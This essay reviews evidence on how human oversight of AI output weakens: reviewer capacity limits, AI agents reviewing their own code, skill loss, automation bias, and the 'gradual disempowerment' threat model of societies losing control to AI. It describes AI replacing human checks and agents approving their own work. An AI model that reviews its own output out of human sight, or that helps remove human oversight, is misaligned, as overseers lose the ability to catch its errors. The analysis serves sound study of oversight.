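Another reply is that accuracy is only one reason to involve a person. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that people can also take responsibility, treat those affected with dignity, or slow a process down. They want lawmakers to say which of these they expect, since a person who is good at one may be useless for another. This is a good reason to keep some human reviewers who catch few errors, but not to count them as a safeguard against errors, so Green's demand for evidence still applies.

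### When output outgrows the reviewers

Even attentive reviewers can check only so much. Gan expresses this limit as a formula for the share of output that gets checked:

φ = m + (1 − m) × V / (κ × G), up to a maximum of 1

Here m is the share of items that software can check mechanically, V is the reviewers' total capacity, κ is the capacity needed to review one item, and G is the number of items. Suppose software checks 20 percent of the items and reviewers have time for half of the rest, so the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the number of items doubles and nothing else changes, reviewers can review only a quarter of the rest, and the checked share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4.

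| Share checked mechanically | Total checked at first | Total checked after volume doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 25% |
| 20% | 60% | 40% |
| 80% | 90% | 85% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

To get back to 60 percent after the doubling, the employer in the second row could hire twice as many reviewers or raise the mechanical share to about 47 percent. Halving the time spent on each item would also work under the formula, because an item counts as checked however briefly someone looked at it. The formula also leaves out how reviewers choose what to check. A team that can read only 40 percent of its output might still catch most serious errors if it picks the riskiest items.

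Routinization could affect the result in either direction. A written standard makes an output easier for software to check, which raises m, but employers also tend to routinize work they want done in large volumes.

The volume of work to review can grow quickly, as it has in software development. Programmers submit a change as a pull request, which someone normally reviews before adding it to the project. On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, AI agents drafted 110 million pull requests in September 2026, about six times as many as in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Their share of all pull requests rose from 17 percent to above 40 percent. These figures imply that the total number of pull requests more than doubled in six months.

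*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45 percent called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as well as human-written ones, and 47 percent said their organizations relied on AI agents to review the code those agents had written. A company that sells AI code review paid for the survey, so it had a reason to emphasize the bottleneck.

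Studies of what reviewers do are less alarming. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article, summarizes research by Fiona Chen and James Stratton on 718 firms. After adopting coding agents, the firms wrote about 30 percent more code but did not complete significantly more work. Reviewers asked for nearly twice as many changes per pull request, although the pull requests were no larger. People at these firms were evidently still rejecting weak drafts, which offset most of the expected gain in speed. Stricter approval rules after outages may explain part of the increase in requested changes.

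In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their projects, along with 228 developers in projects without agents. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends in software development.

Reviewers let through more faults in agents' work than in people's. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, compared 6,774 accepted changes written by agents with 5,044 written by people in the same projects. The odds that a change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents. If 10 percent of human changes needed fixing, for example, about 15 percent of the agents' changes would. Agents made about 70 percent of the fixes to their own changes, so people often didn't have to repair the faults that reviewers missed.

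### Peer review at a large AI conference

Few organizations publish both how much output they receive and how much reviewing they do. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, posts its submissions and reviews online, and Gan used these records to examine both amounts.

| | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions reviewed | 1,565 | 19,474 |
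| Reviews written | 4,764 | 75,859 |
| Reviews per paper | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Average words per review | 404 | 439 |
| Reviewers' average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.77 | 3.62 |

The conference kept up with a twelvefold increase in papers by finding more reviewers. From 2025 it required every submission to have an author registered to review. In the formula, V grew along with G, so every paper still got its reviews.

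The evidence on the quality of the reviews is mixed. The average review was longer in 2026 than in 2019, but shorter than in 2022, when the average peaked at 507 words. Most of the drop in confidence had happened by the 2023 conference, whose papers Gan counts as written before ChatGPT, so AI is unlikely to have caused most of it.

Gan also compared papers that mainly prove theorems, which a reader has to follow, with papers that report benchmark results, which someone could in principle check by running the code again. The correlation between a paper's review score and its later citations fell about as much for benchmark papers (from 0.56 to 0.37) as for proof papers (from 0.55 to 0.38). If ease of checking protected the quality of reviews, the correlation should have fallen less for benchmark papers. Part of the decline reflects the short time recent papers have had to collect citations,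 but that affects both groups.

Gan's explanation is that reviewers read both kinds of paper without rerunning the code, so m is close to zero for both. This corrects the theory that AI is safest where results are easy to verify, because an easy check protects an organization only if someone performs it. However, the comparison covers only one conference, and citations are a crude measure of whether a paper is right.

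### Skill loss among reviewers

Reviewers may also get worse at the work they are supposed to check. The best-known recent evidence comes from Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied colonoscopies at four centers in Poland. The centers had introduced AI that highlights possible polyps on the screen, but doctors still did some examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the centers introduced the AI with 648 from the three months after.

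Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of the later ones. This is a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval: 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. Critics pointed out that the number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may find less. The study also measured how well doctors worked without AI, not how well they caught its mistakes. The two skills overlap, since a doctor must be able to spot a polyp unaided to notice that the AI missed it. Colonoscopy is repetitive but leaves the doctor wide discretion, so if the effect is real, skill loss is not limited to jobs that managers had deskilled.

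### Fewer juniors now and fewer reviewers later

Bainbridge noticed that the automated plants of her time depended on people who had once run them by hand, and she warned that later operators would not have those skills. Catalini and colleagues make a similar argument about AI, which they call the "Missing Junior Loop". People become experts partly by doing routine work, so a company that automates its entry-level work also stops training the people who could later check the machines.

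Gan models the number of senior reviewers, S, as

S(next year) = (1 − δ) × S + μ × N

where δ is the share of seniors who leave each year, N is the number of juniors who started L years earlier, and μ is the share of them who become senior. Over time, S settles at μN/δ. Gan's illustration sets δ at 3.3 percent. If 330 people become senior each year, the profession has 10,000 seniors in the long run. If employers cut junior hiring by a fifth, only 264 eventually become senior each year, and the number of seniors falls toward 8,000.

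The decline would be very slow. If juniors take ten years to become senior, S does not change for the first ten years, and half of the loss takes about another 21 years. A profession could therefore cut its training sharply and have no visible shortage of reviewers for a decade.

Any model where juniors eventually replace seniors would predict a smaller senior workforce. Gan's more distinctive prediction is that each reviewer would also become less skilled, because people who practiced less as juniors would be worse at recognizing errors. Some short-term evidence supports the link between practice and skill. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar code library, with AI help for a randomly chosen half. Those with AI averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterward, compared with 67 percent for the others. But a same-day quiz can't show how skills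 develop over a career, and some of the chores that juniors used to do may have taught them little.

If the long-run prediction is right, automating routine junior tasks would weaken oversight in senior jobs that nobody had routinized. Gan calls the prediction untested, and it will remain untested for years. The fall in junior hiring since 2022 would be the first step in the predicted process, but its cause is still disputed. Catalini and colleagues also expect practice in AI-generated simulations could help people gain expertise faster, which would offset some of the loss.

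### Repetitive checks and difficult checks

Tasks that are difficult but not especially repetitive offer a comparison for judging whether checking fails sooner in routine work. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct only about 20 percent of the time and very experienced ones about 46 percent. The radiologists could overrule the suggestion and had no quota to meet.

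David Lyell and Enrico Coiera (2017) reviewed the evidence on automation bias and found that it occurs even when people have a single task, if the answer is complicated to verify. An older view was that it mainly affects people who are doing several things at once. In five studies, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) asked 731 people to find the exit of a maze with an AI's suggestion, and varied the difficulty. How readily people accepted wrong suggestions depended on how much effort checking took and how much money they could earn by being right.

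Both repetition and difficulty weaken checking, but none of these experiments varied both in a way that would show which matters more. They do suggest that the two failures differ. On a repetitive check, a reviewer can start well and deteriorate within an hour, and an employer can often improve the checking with shorter sessions, fewer prompts or software that does the same check. On a difficult check, the reviewer may be unable to recognize the error even at the start, and rest doesn't help. Approval prompts won't settle how to validate AI-generated ideas, which Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the biggest question that AI agents raise for those who set science policy and fund research.

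People probably stop paying attention soonest where the checking itself is repetitive, whatever the rest of the job is like. This is a narrower claim than saying that oversight is lost first in routinized jobs. Programmers with wide discretion approved nearly every command, while the Allegheny call workers, who process one report after another, still noticed wrong scores. Errors are likely to last longest in work that is hard to verify, because the reviewer may never find out that the approval was a mistake.

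## The argument that human control erodes gradually

The failures of checking described so far each happened within one company, agency or experiment, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is about whole societies. It argues that many small transfers of work and decisions to AI could together leave people unable to steer the economy or the state, even if no AI system tries to seize power. It does not address whether the process would begin in routinized jobs.

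### The premises and which ones concern jobs

Kulveit and colleagues call a social system "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want. They make six claims, only some of which are about work.

| Claim | Connection with jobs |
|---|---|
| Economies, governments and cultures broadly serve people, though nothing guarantees that they will | None directly |
| People keep them that way by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because these systems need human work and judgment | Direct |
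| If the systems need people less, people will have less influence and may get less of what they want | Direct |
| Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively | Partial, since a worker might have resisted |
| Losses of influence in one system spread to the others | Indirect, through wages and taxes |
| If the losses go far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence events | None directly |

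The dependence on human work is easiest to see in the economy. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of national output, and pay for labor has stayed near 60 percent of output for over a century. Companies mostly sell to people who earn their money by working. If AI did the work instead, less money would reach workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want.

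Governments depend on people to pay taxes and to serve as officials and soldiers. An official can apply a harsh rule leniently, and a soldier can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI companies to a "rentier state", which gets its income from oil or similar sources and can give less attention to its citizens. Culture also depends on people, though less through their jobs. A belief that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but AI systems could go on spreading it.

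Competition drives the replacement. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't. Developers can copy an AI system in minutes, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers also face labor laws and payroll taxes when they hire people, but few equivalents when they use AI. Kulveit and colleagues also expect "anticipatory disinvestment", in which companies and students stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon have. If some employers cut junior hiring after 2022 because of what they expected AI to do, as Hosseini and Lichtinger suggested, that would be an early example.

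Losses in one system can spread when people try to repair them with another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Everyone can then afford food, but they depend on the government for income, and the government depends on the companies for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because citizens' welfare then depends on the government staying responsive to voters who have lost their economic leverage over it.

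### Two opposite conclusions about routinized work

One can conclude from these premises and the history of routinization that people lose control first in standardized jobs. Such jobs are cheap to hand over in bulk, and the usual performance measures may look better afterward, so managers have little reason to notice that nobody is exercising judgment anymore. Kulveit and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but parts of it appear elsewhere. *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario in which the first companies and politicians to adopt AI experience only success, which encourages their rivals to follow.

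*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) adds that this erosion could reinforce itself. Institutions treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and bypass it. People then lose expertise and standing, which makes bypassing them look even more reasonable the next time. Cigna's batch denials fit the beginning of this cycle. But the paper is theoretical. It doesn't measure how quickly the cycle would progress, and it doesn't treat standardized work differently from other work.

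The opposite conclusion is that workers who only follow rules never had much control to lose, and that people lose far more when AI takes over management, policy drafting, research and review, where employees decide what the rules should be. This is also an inference, though *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) comes close to it. The paper starts from Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that central planners cannot run an economy because so much useful knowledge is local and hard to pass on. In its example, a café manager knows what the neighborhood likes to eat. As long as only she knows this, the café does better under her control, because having control gives her more reason to keep learning. Once AI can extract that knowledge from sales records, headquarters can decide for every café.

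In their model, central control is certain to produce more value if

λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is the value of an extra unit of the manager's effort when headquarters directs both of its cafés together, divided by its value when headquarters directs only hers. α is the share of that effort's value that she could realize without headquarters. If she could realize 20 percent alone, central control is better when joint direction raises the value of her effort by more than 60 percent. If she could realize nothing alone, any increase is enough. The condition applies only if headquarters can get the local knowledge, and AI changes whether it can.

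Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger companies and less freedom for local managers, and they find early evidence largely consistent with this, though the research on growing industrial concentration mostly concerns older information technology. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, decisions also move from local managers to headquarters, where people still make them. Humans would lose control only if the people at headquarters came to depend on AI themselves. 80,000 Hours imagines a case of such dependence, in which a corporate board overrules its AI's strategy and the share price collapses because the AI's plan was better.

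Managers could also keep their jobs but lose much of their control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, argues that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams are more efficient, they could still outcompete other workers even when their work reflects human values less well. Payroll studies would not show this loss of control, because they would count a policy adviser who passes on lightly edited AI drafts as employed.

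These conclusions could both be true, because one is about where people lose control first and the other is about where they lose the most. The claim about order has weaker support, since AI reached programmers as early as it reached customer service agents, and the consultants in Australia who submitted invented references had wide discretion. The claim about size assumes that discretion is the main source of a worker's control, which is doubtful.

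### What workers could refuse, report or stop

Workers also have informal control, which isn't in their job descriptions. They can make an exception for someone, report abuse, refuse an order or go on strike.

Routinization directly reduces workers' power to make exceptions. Dutch grant officers could once decide how much a student deserved, but the form processors who eventually replaced them could not. AI can't take this power from workers who have already lost it. People in tightly managed jobs still quietly bend rules, but an official with recognized authority can do so more often and more openly. On this point, the view that people lose more when AI takes over discretionary work seems right.

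To report abuse, a worker has to see what is going wrong but doesn't need the authority to change it. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in the department that ran Robodebt, wrote to its head in 2017 to warn that the program was demanding money people did not owe. Her job was fairly standardized, and she understood the problem better than many of her superiors did. She was able to report it, but the program continued for more than two years. If software had handled every case, no employee would have been in a position to notice the problem, though recipients and their lawyers still could have, as they did.

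People's ability to refuse orders shows most clearly that discretion and control differ. Few jobs involve more drill and less official discretion than an ordinary soldier's. In Petrograd in early 1917, officers ordered soldiers to fire on demonstrators. Some obeyed at first, but thousands then mutinied, and the tsar abdicated within days. Such mutinies are rare, and one soldier who refuses usually achieves little. But rulers still have to consider that soldiers might refuse, and they would not have to if machines did the shooting.

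Strikes depend on numbers in the same way. The historian Stephen Norwood describes in *Labor's Flaming Youth* (1990) how thousands of telephone operators in New England went on strike in April 1919, shut down most of the region's telephone service for six days and won higher pay. These women repeated set phrases all day, yet together they could stop a service businesses relied on. AT&T installed its first dial telephones the same year, but the technical and cost reasons discussed earlier are enough to explain the timing.

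In a later essay, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit summarizes the argument by saying that social systems serve people mostly because people are "extremely useful" to them. This fits the operators, who had leverage because the company needed them, whether or not it let them decide anything. Workers without discretion therefore still had some control, although a single operator had very little.

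Workers can also lose this leverage before they lose their jobs. Suppose 100 call-center agents go on strike. If the company has no alternative, every call goes unanswered. If it has an AI system on standby that can take 80 percent of calls, the strike stops only 20 percent of them. Payroll records would not reveal this loss of leverage, because all 100 agents were still employed the day before the strike. Kulveit and colleagues likewise warn that the mere presence of AI alternatives could weaken unions.

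Routinized workers held differing amounts of this power just before AI arrived. Simple tasks make strikers easier to replace, but they also bring many people with the same complaints together in one building. Only about 6 percent of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union, so most American call-center agents probably had little organized leverage left. Routinized workers in public transport or ports often have much more. Their power depends on which services or operations stop when they stop working, which a score for how routine their tasks are would not measure.

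### Were people in control to begin with?

The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), called the paper one of the smarter arguments he had seen but was "very far from convinced". He asked when humans were ever in control. He argued that a lone individual has almost no bargaining power if the rest of society unites against him, yet societies rarely unite to exploit anyone except criminals. He expected many people to own AI and saw no reason to think AI systems would collude against humans, so he thought lasting checks and balances were more likely.

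In the newsletter essay *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) replied that the paper's argument doesn't depend on collusion. He argued that nobody planned the course of history, but rulers and companies needed people's cooperation, and things broke down when they treated people badly enough. He also doubted that ownership would preserve control, because an owner who lets an AI system act freely will outcompete one who insists on approving its decisions. His reply answers Cowen's point about collusion but is less convincing about ownership, since a company can leave daily decisions to an AI system and still pay its profits to shareholders, as companies with human managers do.

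A 2026 forum essay, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, disputes the first claim, arguing that institutions were already serving people poorly. It cites Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's research on 1,779 American policy questions between 1981 and 2002, which found that majorities generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organized interests. The essay concludes that dependence on AI will develop faster than Kulveit and colleagues assume. But if voters had so little influence, AI also has less of it to erode. The findings are more relevant to the claim that elections could protect people after their work loses its value.

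### Whether owners, voters and laws are enough

Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, agrees that people may stop earning wages but denies that humanity as a whole would lose economic power. The income would go to the people who own the companies and data centers, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. Officials would keep their legal authority. He therefore expects power to concentrate in a small group of people. He guesses that everyone could still lose power after developers solve the technical problem of making AI do what people intend, but that this is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

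He also questions whether handing over decisions is bad. People can be selfish and incompetent, and an AI system that reliably pursued their interests might give them more effective control over their lives. That is possible, but someone would have to know that the system was reliable, and the experiments on checking suggest that people often can't tell when an AI system's answers are wrong.

Davidson's objection is strong against the prediction that all humans lose control, but it is less reassuring for most workers. A clerk and her manager who both lose their jobs and their leverage have lost control, even if a few shareholders have gained it. People can also keep formal authority after they stop making the decisions. The British king, for example, makes almost none of the decisions that governments make in his name. But it took a civil war and a revolution to take most of that power from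 the monarchy, so the example doesn't show that officials would let theirs go without noticing.

The evidence that governments neglect people whose work they don't need is mixed. Norway has been rich in oil since the 1970s and remains a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions are older than its oil industry. Pensioners don't work, yet politicians in many countries court them. But workers may support pensions because they expect to retire, and this support could weaken if nobody worked. Even Mowshowitz doubts that the link between taxes and representation is crucial, and puts more weight on people's ability to strike or rebel.

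Davidson adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. That is true of many losses, but training is an exception. In Gan's model, a cut in junior hiring causes no visible shortage of senior reviewers for years, and training replacements would then take more years.

### How fast organizations change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to be transformative but think the speed of human and organizational change will limit its effects more than its abilities will. They place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and people who want to protect existing institutions from disruption. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

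They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first test of AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. If the gap lasts, people will keep research and other discretionary work longer than they keep easily verified work, which would delay the larger loss of control.

Organizations can be slow to change, as the history of telephone switching shows, but an employer can remove a human check much faster than it can redesign a whole job. The Australian government removed such a check with Robodebt when it stopped requiring an officer to find people's actual incomes. Where human review slows the work most, managers have a reason to remove it first.

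Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions as well as preserve them. They ask, for example, whether regulators could make drug testing faster, perhaps with more computer simulation, because clinical trials limit how much AI can speed up medicine. Faster testing could save lives, but trials are slow partly because people are checking whether a drug is safe. A reformer would have to work out which delays protect patients.

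### Safeguards and the evidence for them

If people lose control first in standardized work, the obvious safeguard is to protect human review where organizations make decisions in bulk. An agency could cap the number of cases per reviewer, let reviewers stop a whole batch, and protect staff who report errors. Robodebt offers some support, because officers previously had to seek payroll records, which limited how many debts they could raise. The Allegheny call workers also caught wrong scores when they had independent information. But these are single cases. Researchers could get better evidence by introducing such rules in some offices before others and comparing how many wrong decisions each office corrected.

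Mowshowitz points out that even when oversight is mandatory, reviewers have little reason to argue with the AI if they know that they slow everything down and that the company can replace them. Employers could partly address this by making reviewers independent of the managers whose work they hold up, much as many countries protect judges from dismissal for unwelcome rulings. However, job security would not help reviewers who can't understand the decisions they review.

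Unions and works councils could replace some of the leverage that workers lose when AI can do strikers' work. The comparisons described earlier link German works councils to broader jobs, but they don't show whether the councils preserve anyone's ability to stop a harmful decision.

If people lose more in discretionary work, governments could instead reserve certain management and policy decisions for people, and employers could keep junior positions that AI has made unprofitable. Kulveit and colleagues propose taxing AI revenue to subsidize human participation in important sectors, and the subsidy could fund these junior positions. They also want AI's output in law and science to remain understandable to humans, and they suggest tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI makes. Tracking that share would miss most of the harm in a case like Robodebt, where ministers and officials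 made the major decision and software applied it.

Since 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, because it was concerned that heavy use of automation was weakening their skills. The evidence that such practice helps is weaker for office work. The experiment in which programmers learned less with AI help suggests that unaided practice matters, but nobody has followed trainees long enough to see whether protecting junior jobs produces better reviewers.

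Kulveit and colleagues write that the limits on AI they propose would mostly be stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs, the more companies will try to get around it, and countries that refuse to adopt it may grow faster. They also state that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

They also propose giving people AI delegates that argue for their interests and can keep up with other AI systems. Davidson suggests something similar for politics. A delegate might help a benefits claimant challenge a decision that no human official has read, and it would cost far less than a lawyer. But the claimant would still need a way to tell when the delegate was wrong.
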